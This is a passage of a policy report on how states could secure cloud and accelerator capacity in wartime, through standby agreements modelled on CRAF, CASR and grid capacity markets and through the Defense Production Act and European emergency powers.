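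AWS's rule of planning for the loss of one zone is sensible for accidents. If each zone fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two of three zones will be down on the same day about once in 900 years. Independence is a fair assumption for a burst pipe or a faulty transformer, but not for attacks, because an enemy who has found one data centre can find the next. The zones in an AWS region are also close enough together that a long-range drone able to reach one can usually reach the others.

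Rising demand multiplies these margins. If a war quadruples the need for machines and destroys two of three zones, the state has to hold 4 × 3 = 12 times its peacetime requirement in that region. A service that needs 300 machines in peacetime would need 3,600, and the extra 3,300 would cost about $909 million a year. Hardly any government would pay that for one service, so states would have to decide beforehand which work to drop, or arrange for capacity far from the fighting.

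### How Ukraine moved its data abroad

Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds in 2022. Its law had prohibited this until parliament changed it about a week before Russia attacked on 24 February. Ministries then began copying their registers to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices because transferring so much data over wartime internet connections would have been slow. Staff filled them and carried them out through Poland, and Amazon later put the total rescued at more than ten petabytes. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems abroad within weeks.

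The timing mattered. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that June that one of Russia's early cruise missiles had targeted a government data centre. Tax records, land registers and other public services survived because copies were held in countries that Russia chose not to attack. Customers of the Bahrain region also had time to act between the damage in March and the loss of the region in April, and according to AWS most of them used it. Companies and agencies in the UAE had less than a day between the failure of one zone and the next.

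Ukraine's success is only partly a precedent for a state that needs accelerators. Ukraine moved mainly data and ordinary software, which need disks and standard processors. A state can copy a land register months before it needs the copy, but it cannot save unused accelerator-hours for later. Spare machines were also easier to find then than in 2026, though if the Telegraph was right, Ukraine's move still contributed to the later shortage in UK South.

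The providers gave much of this help voluntarily and free of charge. Their home governments were backing Ukraine, and the publicity was good. Ukraine had no contract that obliged Amazon or Microsoft to provide capacity, so a state can't infer from Ukraine's experience what would happen if it needed machines that paying customers were already using.

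## Standby agreements for commercial data centres

A standby agreement obliges a provider to clear machines for the state even if other customers are using them. Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, helped Ukraine voluntarily. The American proposals for such agreements draw on older schemes in aviation and electricity and a newer one for satellites.

### From enrolment to release

Suppose a state wants the right to use 5,000 accelerators for thirty days, and a provider enrols a quarter of its 20,000-accelerator site. The contract specifies the building, the type of chip, and whether the 5,000 must form one connected cluster. Retraining a large model requires a connected cluster because the chips constantly exchange results. A state that only wants to run trained models could use 500 chips at each of ten sites.

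Officials then inspect the building, its network and its staff, and accredit the enrolled part for classified data. They must repeat the inspection whenever the provider changes the equipment, which may be every couple of years.

The state pays a retainer for as long as it wants the right to use the capacity in an emergency. The retainer covers the provider's costs of staying ready, such as security-cleared staff and discounts for customers who agree to be moved. It also pays for drills, in which the provider takes real customers off some machines at an hour it didn't choose, and the state loads its software and times the whole process. A drill that clears 200 accelerators costs little but doesn't prove that the provider could clear 5,000.

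To activate the agreement, an authorised official sends the order, which starts the notice period. The provider stops placing new work on the enrolled machines and removes the pre-emptible customers, who get two minutes' warning on AWS. Customers in the middle of a long training run need more time to save their progress. The provider then wipes the machines and connects them to the state's network, and the state loads its models and data.

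The state pays for the hours it uses at a rate fixed in advance, since it would have little bargaining power during an emergency. At $4 per accelerator per hour, 5,000 accelerators for thirty days cost $14.4 million. Afterwards the provider wipes the machines again and the other customers return. The contract needs a test for when the state's use ends, because many emergencies have no clear end. The COVID-19 consortium's executive committee told the White House that a reserve should define criteria for deactivation as well as activation.

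### The terms that decide whether the machines arrive

A provider could sign a standby agreement and owe the state very little, depending on six terms.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice time | As soon as practicable | A fixed number of hours, tested in drills |
| Share of capacity | A percentage of whatever is free | A number of accelerators of a named type |
| Place | Any of the provider's regions | Named, accredited sites, some far from likely fighting |
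| Trigger | A declaration of war | An order from a named official, with limits on its use |
| Penalty | A credit on the next bill | A payment for each missing accelerator-hour, well above the price of a sale |
| Evicted customers' losses | Left to the provider and its customers to settle afterwards | Customers accept the risk in advance for a lower price |

The trigger for a standby agreement is hard to set. If an official can activate the agreement for any busy week, the provider has to assume that this will happen and charge more. If activation requires a declaration of war, the state may have no right to the machines during a cyberattack or in the weeks before an invasion, when it would most want to prepare.

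Evicted customers can lose much more than the state pays to use the machines. If each missing accelerator-hour costs them $20, losing 5,000 accelerators for thirty days costs them $72 million, five times the state's payment. Customers who bear this loss without having agreed to it will avoid enrolled sites, and officials may hesitate to activate the agreement if the state has to cover it. The cheapest option is to enrol machines whose users can stop work, and to pay those users through a discount.

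In a boom, few such machines may be available. AWS has sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027, and a customer who has booked a block for years has no reason to accept a new eviction clause. A state therefore has to get the clause into contracts when providers sign them. A standby programme that began in late 2026 might not reach the best accelerators until 2028 unless the state bought out existing customers.

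### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet rewards airlines

The US military has had standby rights over commercial aircraft since 1951. Airlines volunteer part of their fleets to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) and fly missions for US Transportation Command, usually well away from the fighting, which frees military aircraft for dangerous areas. Davenport's *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve* describes three stages of activation. Stage I covers minor regional crises and disaster relief, stage II a major war in one region, and stage III national mobilisation. Airlines have 24 to 48 hours to get their aircraft ready, depending on the stage.

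The military has activated the fleet three times, never beyond stage II. During the Gulf War, from August 1990 to May 1991, commercial airlines carried 67% of the troops and 25% of the air cargo to the region, and 85% of the troops and 42% of the air cargo home. The second activation supported the invasion of Iraq and ended in June 2003. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan. According to Federal Times, the airlines flew more than 420 flights from way stations outside Kabul, while the military handled the airport, which was more dangerous.

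Together the activations cover about 2–3% of the fleet's history, depending on when the second one began. (Federal Times puts its start in February 2002, more than a year before the invasion.) That is close to the 2% of hours assumed in the earlier example of a rare emergency, but it is only a rough guide, because emergencies other than wars and evacuations also need compute.

Airlines that enrol get preference when the military buys peacetime transport, so their retainer is business that the military needs to place anyway. A state could offer cloud providers the same deal, but in 2026 it would be worth much less to them because they already can't serve all their commercial customers. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, is also small. Its ceiling is $9 billion through 2028, or about $1.6 billion a year over its life, which is less than 1%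 of AWS's current annual sales alone. Providers also get business from intelligence agencies, and they may value goodwill in Washington for other reasons, such as permits for power lines.

Nguyen writes in *The Case for CASR* that the military's reserve programmes for aircraft and ships had problems that took decades to solve, and that some parts remain untested. During the Gulf War, the government struggled to find crews for its reserve ships, and activating the aircraft reserve threatened the airlines' profitable summer season. A compute reserve could fail in similar ways, for instance if machines were free but too few technicians had clearance to enter the building.

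An airliner is also easier to borrow than a data centre. It needs no accreditation to carry soldiers and can fly to them, whereas the state has to send its data to an accelerator.

### The Space Force's copy

Since 2022 the US Space Force has been adapting the air fleet model to satellites through its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve (CASR), which is meant to let the military call on commercial satellite services in a war. In January 2026 CASR's director said the first contracts, which the military could "turn on very quickly" in a crisis, would be ready by September, DefenseScoop reported. The Space Force announced the first contracts on 22 October.

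The six companies are Anduril, Intrack, Slingshot, LeoLabs, the Australian firm EOS and the Canadian firm Northstar (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*). All six track objects in orbit and already work with the military unit that buys such data. Space Systems Command says they will supply agreed services "during periods of increased demand" (Defense Daily, *Space Systems Command Makes CASR Awards for Space Domain Awareness*).

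The six contracts are worth only $1.37 million in total, and industry sources say such contracts tend to last no more than six months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force names first six CASR space tracking firms*, which relays a Breaking Defense report. That is about $228,000 per company, less than the average of $275,000 that four unnamed companies received for a 90-day pilot in 2025. The total would rent 5,000 accelerators at $4 an hour each for less than three days. The programme's director, Colonel Tim Trimailo, said more companies could join later.

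Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected that "companies do not build extra capacity for sport" and need payment to keep it. This applies even more to cloud providers, because an accelerator running the state's work can't run anyone else's at the same time, while a company that tracks satellites can often sell the same data to one more customer.

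The Space Force has also not settled whether Washington could make a company stop serving other customers during a conflict, which for a cloud provider would mean evicting them. Nor has it settled whether the Pentagon would compensate a company whose satellites an enemy destroys. By contrast, the US government can insure airlines against war damage on reserve flights.

The drills have at least exposed such gaps early. The Space Force held a wargame with more than a dozen representatives of the satellite communications industry in late March 2025 (Sodders, *Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve hits major milestone with first wargaming event*) and another on tracking objects in orbit that July. Defense Daily's *Industry Raises Questions on U.S. Space Force CASR* reported that in an earlier wargame, military operators wanted to use commercial satellites, but company representatives pointed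 out that no contract allowed it. Planners could make the same mistake in an exercise that assumes access to a commercial cloud without a contract for it.

Satellite communications may be a better model for compute than aircraft. Craig Miller, who ran the government business of the satellite company Viasat, told C4ISRNET in an interview carried by Federal Times that modern networks can shift capacity between customers, so the government could keep capacity on retainer without taking possession of anything. Cloud providers move customers between machines in much the same way every day. Miller also suggested that a company could "hand over the keys" to part of its network in a crisis if the government covered the company's losses. This would reassure a military worried about foreign pressure on the company.

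### How electricity grids punish absence

Electricity, like computing capacity, is hard to store, and it has the most developed market for availability. In a capacity market, the grid operator holds an auction, often years in advance, and pays the winning power stations to be available when supply is tight, separately from any electricity they sell. Stations that fail to deliver in an emergency pay a penalty. Operators also pay factories to switch off when asked, which is similar to what a provider's other customers must do under a standby agreement.

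PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, DC, raised its penalties for power stations that fail to deliver in emergencies after the cold snap of January 2014, when more than a fifth of its generating capacity failed. It based the new hourly penalty on the yearly cost of a new power station, minus what the station would earn from selling electricity, and divided this by 30, the number of emergency hours it expected in a year. A station that missed all 30 hours would lose roughly the yearly cost of a replacement, after those earnings.

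The same method gives a penalty for compute. An accelerator that costs $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. If emergencies take up 2% of hours, or about 175 a year, dividing the annual cost by those hours gives a penalty of $100 for each missing accelerator-hour. A provider that delivered only 4,500 of 5,000 accelerators for thirty days would owe $36 million. It would have earned $1.44 million by keeping its other customers on those 500 machines, so it would have a strong financial reason to move them off.

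The state pays for that incentive through the retainer. A provider that expects to miss one promised hour in ten will want about $1,750 more a year per accelerator to cover its likely penalties. A provider that is less confident it can deliver will want more or refuse to sign, which gives the state some warning before the emergency.

Penalties don't guarantee delivery. When Winter Storm Elliott struck in December 2022, nearly a quarter of PJM's capacity failed despite the tougher rules, largely because the cold hit many gas plants and their fuel supply at the same time. PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties, and a settlement later cut the total by about a third. A state that fined a provider for failing to deliver during a war could expect a similar dispute, and it would still have lacked the machines during the emergency.

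Grid operators also have a simpler trigger, because they can measure how close the system is to running short, and power stations rarely dispute that an emergency exists. In Great Britain a station is liable only if the operator gave at least four hours' notice. Data centres have no comparable measure of whether a border crisis justifies evicting a hospital's software supplier, so their standby agreements have to name a person who decides.

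### From the COVID-19 consortium to the 2021 blueprint

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium had no standby agreement. Its members volunteered machines, starting in March 2020. By October 2021 it had supported over 100 projects and had 43 members from several countries, with a combined computing power of more than 600 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), according to the National Science and Technology Council. For the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations use, 600 petaflops is roughly equal to 18,000 H100s, though the members also kept other work running on their machines.

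The consortium shows that a reserve can start quickly when the work is public and everybody agrees there is an emergency. It used the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing proposals, which saved weeks of setup. But without formal agreements it couldn't take on confidential work, such as a company's drug research. The council concluded that contracts negotiated beforehand, and earlier contact with health and emergency agencies, would have made the consortium more useful to patients.

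Its blueprint for a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve therefore focused on preparation. A programme office would draw up scenarios and activation criteria, sign agreements with providers, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve activations, including for crises that matched none of the scenarios. The office would cost an estimated $2 million a year, and the software linking the members' machines another $2 million.

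The blueprint's best idea is to compensate displaced users with extra capacity outside emergencies. The government would pay for about 20% more capacity than an agency's computing centre needed, and the centre would hand over a much larger share of its machines in an emergency. Suppose a centre with 1,000 accelerators gets 200 more and gives up 600 during an emergency. Its usual users then have 600, or 400 fewer than without the scheme. In a year with one thirty-day emergency, they lose 12,000 accelerator-days during the emergency and gain 67,000 over the rest of the year. They gain overall unless emergencies take up more than a third of the year.

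This works because the extra machines do useful research between emergencies. It would suit a public supercomputer centre whose users can wait a month. Commercial customers with deadlines would want more than that. The blueprint left the question of paying cloud companies to later experiments.

Little of what the blueprint describes exists so far. The government has a pilot programme office, whose members include the Department of Defense, the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists two activities for the programme office, a tabletop exercise and a workshop in March 2025.

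*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes an exercise on 21 August 2024 in which federal officials worked through two hypothetical crises and discussed how the reserve would operate and what would keep agencies from taking part. A summary of the exercise appeared only the following March. Such an exercise can settle who contacts whom, but it can't show how long a computer centre needs to clear its machines.

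### The proposals of 2026

The Iran war revived the idea, this time for the armed forces. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the case for it during the war (Carroll, 2026, *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*). She argues that armed forces will have to retrain their AI models as an enemy adapts, which can take thousands of accelerators at once. The military could fill its own classified data centres with enough chips for the peak, but the chips would sit idle between crises, and buying them would push up prices when chips are already scarce.

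Carroll proposes running classified work on commercial accelerators under emergency conditions defined in advance. Current rules require such work to run in dedicated facilities under government control, typically on military bases and staffed only by US citizens. She would replace physical separation with software that controls who can see the data and removes every trace of it afterwards. She notes that Google Cloud already protects sensitive government data this way. She also wants contracts modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and research into these security methods.

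Her example from Google covers only unclassified data, though. Secret data attracts better-equipped spies, and the staff of a commercial site, who may include foreign nationals, can physically touch the machines. Carroll accepts that software controls can fail but argues that the risk may be worth taking if it lets the military retrain a model in days instead of weeks. Her argument is plausible for a model that recognises a new type of enemy drone, but much less so when the data would reveal a human source. A standby agreement could therefore cover only some levels of classification.

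In August, Andreas Theodoropoulos of the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve. In peacetime, the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres, and secure and certify them so that they could switch to classified work in a war. He also modelled his proposal on the air fleet, and argued that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon plans for.

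The two proposals differ on when the security work happens. Theodoropoulos would finish it before the emergency, which costs money every year but leaves officials less to decide on the first night. Carroll relies more on software that could make ordinary sites acceptable, which would make far more machines available if officials trusted it. A state could begin by certifying a few sites and add others as the software improves.

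The Pentagon's own plan depends less on commercial sites. According to DefenseScoop, its budget request would pay for new hardened data centres, accredited for the most sensitive intelligence and filled with the Pentagon's own accelerators. This is close to the stockpile that Carroll warns against, although the military plans to use it every day. An estimate of the military's routine needs would show how much of the capacity is a reserve.

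The Army is trying something in between. In March 2026 it conditionally chose investment firms to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, in exchange for access to computing power (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In November it offered land at nine bases and said it would accept only proposals that include their own power generation (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A site on a base already has a fence and guards, which should make accreditation easier. But a share of the computing power does not give the Army a right to more in an emergency, so the leases would need the terms in the table above.

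### Whether classified work can get in on time

Accrediting a site often takes many months, and more than a year if the provider has to rebuild rooms or get security clearances for new staff. If officials left this until a war began, they would have to either wait or waive their own rules without having tested the waiver.

Accrediting a hall in peacetime avoids delay at activation only if the provider maintains the accreditation. That is difficult if the hall's 5,000 accelerators serve commercial customers every day, because uncleared staff go in and out and the provider replaces equipment. Officials could seal the hall at activation, send uncleared staff away and inspect it before loading any data, but the inspection also takes time. They could instead keep uncleared staff out at all times, but this raises the retainer and puts off some customers.

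Moving the data can be the slowest step. The table gives transfer times over an otherwise empty line at full speed, which real lines rarely reach.

| Data | 10 gigabits a second | 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model of 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 petabyte of satellite images | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 petabytes, about what Amazon moved for Ukraine | 93 days | 9 days |

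A state could start running a finished model on new images almost at once, but retraining it on a large archive might have to wait days for the data to reach the site. The state could avoid this delay by storing an encrypted copy of the archive there beforehand and keeping the key. The provider couldn't read the data until activation, and the state would pay to store and update the copy.

Even a well-prepared agreement may be too slow for the most urgent work. Checking images of a missile launcher, for example, can't wait for a notice period, so a state would need some machines already running on its networks. Standby capacity could take over less urgent work from those machines, or arrive on the second day of an emergency.

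### Several claimants for the same machines

A provider could sell standby access to the same 5,000 accelerators to more than one state and hope that the states never need the machines at the same time. If two states each have emergencies in 2% of hours and these are independent, both will need the machines at once for about 3.5 hours a year. The overlap rises to about 175 hours if the same events always cause both emergencies, which is much closer to the situation of two allies facing the same enemy.

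Competing claims can also come from within one government. The pilot office's members include the Army and the National Institutes of Health, and if an epidemic broke out during a war, both would have a good case for using the same computers. The blueprint would have a federal body approve the rules for allocating computers. If each ministry signed its own agreement, there would be no such body to settle conflicts, so the contracts would have to rank the claims.

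Two companies can also promise the same machines by accident. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller companies such as CoreWeave. A state that signed one agreement with Microsoft and another with CoreWeave might think it had 10,000 accelerators when both companies were counting on the same 5,000. An agreement should therefore list the machines by building, forbid the provider from promising them to anyone else, and let state inspectors check.

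### Enrolled sites as targets

Enrolling a data centre may make it a more attractive target. David Gauthier, a former official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a satellite conference in Washington that commercial satellites come under constant threat as soon as their owners announce that they work for the military, Federal Times reported. An airliner in the reserve fleet can stay away from the fighting, but a satellite or a data centre at a publicly known address can't.

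The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective partly by its "purpose", which lawyers usually take to mean its intended future use. An enemy could argue that a signed standby agreement shows such a purpose before the state has used a single machine. Defense.info argues that once a facility contributes meaningfully to military activity, hosting commercial and military work together becomes a liability. Hospitals and banks that rely on the same building would share the risk without having agreed to it.

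Staying out of a reserve offers a data centre limited protection, since Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf anyway. But enrolment would matter to insurers, customers choosing a region, and an enemy with only a few long-range missiles. A state could keep the list of sites secret, though this would hide the danger from the other tenants. It could also put the reserve in a separate building on a larger campus, so that an attack on the reserve would be less likely to destroy everything around it.

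Spreading the enrolled machines over several distant sites reduces what an enemy gains from each strike. To keep 5,000 accelerators available after losing one of three sites, a state would enrol 2,500 at each, which is the usual 50% margin. That margin is cheaper than in an ordinary reservation, because a retainer on a machine that someone else is using costs far less than a second machine. The arrangement suits work that can run in separate clusters. A training run that needs all 5,000 together would need a full-sized cluster at two of the sites to survive the loss of either, and both would have to hold the data.

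## Legal priority for governments and its limits with foreign providers

Instead of paying in advance, a state can legally order a provider to serve it first in an emergency. A provider that signs a standby agreement accepts the risk beforehand, usually for money, whereas a legal order takes machines from people who never agreed to give them up. The best-developed law of this kind is the US Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War.

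### How a rated order displaces other customers

Title I of the act lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Department of Commerce applies this power to most industries through a regulation, *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. Officials rate priority orders either DO or DX. DO orders go ahead of ordinary orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. Only a few programmes approved by the Pentagon's leaders can use DX.

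If the Pentagon wanted 5,000 accelerators for thirty days, its order would need a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), an official's signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. The provider would then have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or ten for a DX order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets officials demand a faster answer to an order for emergency preparedness, within as little as six hours if a disaster has struck or twelve if one is imminent. This fast track exists mainly to protect civilians, so it suits the response to an attack on the American power grid better than an air campaign abroad.

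The provider can't refuse just because other customers have booked its machines, and it must charge the Pentagon no more than it charges others for a comparable order. It has to rearrange its schedule only as far as the delivery date requires, so it could start with free machines, then take back pre-emptible ones, then divert new ones arriving that week. If these aren't enough, it has to take machines from paying customers, because the duty extends to services a company is already performing for someone else. The provider chooses which customers lose machines. If it rents capacity from a company such as CoreWeave, it passes the rating on, and that company has to obey it too.

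A rating helps less against other rated orders. Between two orders with the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The Pentagon rates roughly 300,000 orders a year, nearly all of them DO. In a war, a new DO order could displace a shopping site but not a defence contractor already using the machines under a DO order.

Under the act, a company that wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, which 5,000 accelerators at $4 an hour each would earn in half an hour. The act also allows up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. The threat of prison or a court order, and the value of federal business, probably matter more than the fine.

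### Allocation and government takeover

If rated orders aren't enough, the government can use allocations to decide how a whole industry uses its capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the current procedures. The Commerce Department can make a company set capacity aside for rated orders that haven't arrived yet, divert capacity from one use to another, or cap the amount that goes to a particular use. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets it address an order to a whole class of companies by publishing the order in the Federal Register.

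A set-aside is a compulsory capacity reservation. Commerce could require every large cloud provider to keep 2% of its accelerators free for a month, and the providers would probably bear the cost of the idle machines. A set-aside ordered in the tense weeks before a war would be much more useful than a rated order on its first night, because the machines would already be free when the state needed them.

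The President must find that a material is scarce and essential, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption, before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The statute requires this finding only for such controls, so a single rated order for 5,000 accelerators wouldn't need it. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the finding as a condition for any use of Title I.

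Neither power lets officials run the company. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, but that provision expired in 1953. In April 1952, President Truman tried to seize the steel mills without using that provision, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge blocked him within three weeks, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. An older communications law lets the President take control of "wire communication" facilities in a war, but it is doubtful that this covers a data centre full of accelerators.

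### Whether the act covers cloud services

The act covers "materials, services, and facilities", which includes renting out accelerators, though it doesn't mention cloud computing. Federal rules put Commerce in charge of everything except food, energy, health, transport and water, which they assign to other departments, according to a copy of the rules at Lexaris. Commerce's regulation excludes certain communications services, and a provider could argue that this exception covers part of its business. The argument is weak for accelerators because they are used for calculation.

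The government has already used the act on compute, though only to get information. In October 2023, President Biden cited it in an executive order requiring companies to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The courts have not settled whether a rated order can force a commercial cloud provider to displace other customers, so a provider could plausibly challenge one.

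A provider would have a better argument for refusing if the Pentagon asked for accredited machines, because a company may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. If it has 5,000 accelerators in an ordinary data centre and none in an accredited one, the order can get the Pentagon only the ordinary machines. Officials could then waive their security rules or use the machines only for unclassified work.

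### Who bears the displaced customers' losses

The act protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas put military work first and delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines. Eastern sued and won about $25 million at trial, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the protection also applied when officials had asked for priority informally.

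The displaced customer usually can't recover its losses from the government either. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for the year, and Omnia, a firm with a contract to buy some of it cheaply, lost its expected profit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract.

Something similar happened to the drug company Horizon Therapeutics during the pandemic. It paid a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to make its medicine for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020, government orders for COVID-19 vaccines took over Horizon's production slots at Catalent, and Horizon's sales of the drug fell from more than $300 million in one quarter to about $2 million in the next. A software company that rents accelerators from AWS is in much the same position as Horizon.

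The customers evicted for the Pentagon's 5,000 accelerators would therefore probably bear their whole loss, which was five times the state's payment in the earlier standby example, while the provider would earn about as much as before. This makes compulsion cheap for the government and gives officials little reason to return the machines promptly. The provider's legal protection is limited abroad. A German hospital evicted by an American order could sue in a German court, which wouldn't be bound by the act, though the provider could cite the "government action" exclusion in its contract.

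### Whether the act is in force

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During the first, which covered most of the Gulf War, the government had to rely on older laws that let it place compulsory orders. Those laws were written for products and materials, so they would be a poor fit for cloud services.

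In December 2025 Congress extended the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended the act until the stopgap expires on 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the law on 2 September.

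So the act was still in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported no new funding law as of 3 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable, and the White House wanted one that could run to the end of March. The House's annual defence bill would renew the act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, but Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported in late October that the bill had stalled in the Senate. The provision that protects companies from damages doesn't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so a provider that had already obeyed an order would keep its defence even if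 the act lapsed.

A separate House bill, H.R. 7688, would also extend the act to 2031 but would let the President use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That condition may restrict very little, since the United States has had a declared emergency over Iran since 1979. The bill would also limit controls on the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A committee approved it 41–0 in April.

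### European and British powers

The closest European equivalent is the EU Chips Act of 2023, which covers only chips. If the Council declares a semiconductor crisis, the Commission can, as a last resort, issue "priority-rated orders" that oblige certain chip plants to serve critical sectors, including defence and digital infrastructure, before their other customers. These plants accepted this possibility in return for a special status or public support. They get a fair price and protection from claims for breach of contract.

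An EU priority order wouldn't help a ministry that needs accelerators next week. A chip takes months to make, and no factory in the EU makes accelerators such as the H100, which come from TSMC in Taiwan. The order also can't move a customer off a machine already running in Frankfurt.

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply in May 2026, is broader in scope but weaker, because companies can decline when the Commission asks them to prioritise goods it needs in a declared emergency. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025, had the different aim of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

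National law goes further. Under powers France rewrote in 2023, its ministers can requisition people, goods and services by decree if a present or foreseeable threat endangers the country's essential activities. These powers seem to cover a data centre near Paris and the staff who run it.

Britain has no standing system of priority ratings like the American one. It would probably rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which ministers can make emergency regulations that allow the state to requisition property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage in the UK, and existing law must be inadequate. A war in the Gulf that overloaded British intelligence analysts might not meet this test. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used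 these powers, even during the pandemic.

| Law | What the state can do | Whether it reaches cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, rated orders | Make a supplier fill its order first | Probably |
| US Defense Production Act, allocation | Reserve, divert or cap an industry's capacity | Probably |
| EU Chips Act | Make certain chip plants fill its orders first | No |
| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Ask suppliers to prioritise goods | Hardly, and suppliers can decline |
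| French defence code | Requisition people, goods and services | Yes, in France |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Requisition property through emergency regulations | Probably, for an emergency threatening the UK |

### The case for waiting and the case against

The best argument for relying on these powers is that a state doesn't have to guess in advance how much compute it will need. The Pentagon's use of AI rose so much during the Iran war that an official who had bought a reserve beforehand would almost certainly have bought the wrong amount. A rated order can be for 500 accelerators or 50,000, depending on the need. It also draws on a provider's whole fleet, while a reservation or standby agreement covers specific machines that a fire or a missile may have destroyed. These powers also cost almost nothing in years without an emergency.

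However, compelling providers does not create more machines. In October 2026 Trump invoked a different part of the DPA to spend $150 million on raising fuel production. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that "there is no slack in U.S. refining", so political will couldn't increase production. A state has more options with a full cloud than with a full refinery, because it can take machines from less urgent users.

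Compelling a provider to give the state priority also does not create accredited sites, and nobody has rehearsed the process. So the state finds out only during the emergency how long the provider takes to clear its machines, whether the network connects and whether the models load.

Officials may also do damage if they choose what to switch off, because they can't see what depends on it. In October 2025 a fault in one AWS database service in Virginia disrupted British banks and the UK's tax authority. Someone working from a list of customers would have had little reason to link that service to those institutions. A rated order is safer in this respect than an allocation or a takeover because the provider's own engineers pick the customers to move, though they may still favour the largest ones.

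Lawsuits would probably come too late to stop the state from getting its machines, though the courts took only weeks to make Truman return the steel mills he had seized. Evicting customers would do more lasting damage. If AWS had to clear 5,000 accelerators without warning, some customers would move work to countries whose governments seem less likely to interfere.

These arguments are strongest against using the law alone. A state can sign a standby agreement, accredit the site, run the drills and then put a priority rating on the activation order. The rating would protect the provider from claims by customers who hadn't accepted eviction, and the government could go to court if the provider stalled.

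### When supplier and state disagree about terms

A provider with spare capacity and a willing customer can still fail to reach a deal. In February 2026, just before the war in Iran began, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its Claude models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

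The dispute was about a model, but cloud providers have similar rules on use. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit was storing data from mass surveillance of Palestinians on Azure. A rated order might not settle such a dispute, because the American regulation lets a supplier reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. A company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would answer that a supplier can't choose which wars to serve, and a court would need time to decide. A state can avoid this by agreeing on permitted uses in writing before it moves any work to the provider.

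### When the provider is foreign

Most states rent cloud capacity from companies subject to another government's authority. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market, and European companies about 15%. A Dutch or Polish order can apply to these companies' local subsidiaries and buildings, but not to their parent companies or machines in the United States.

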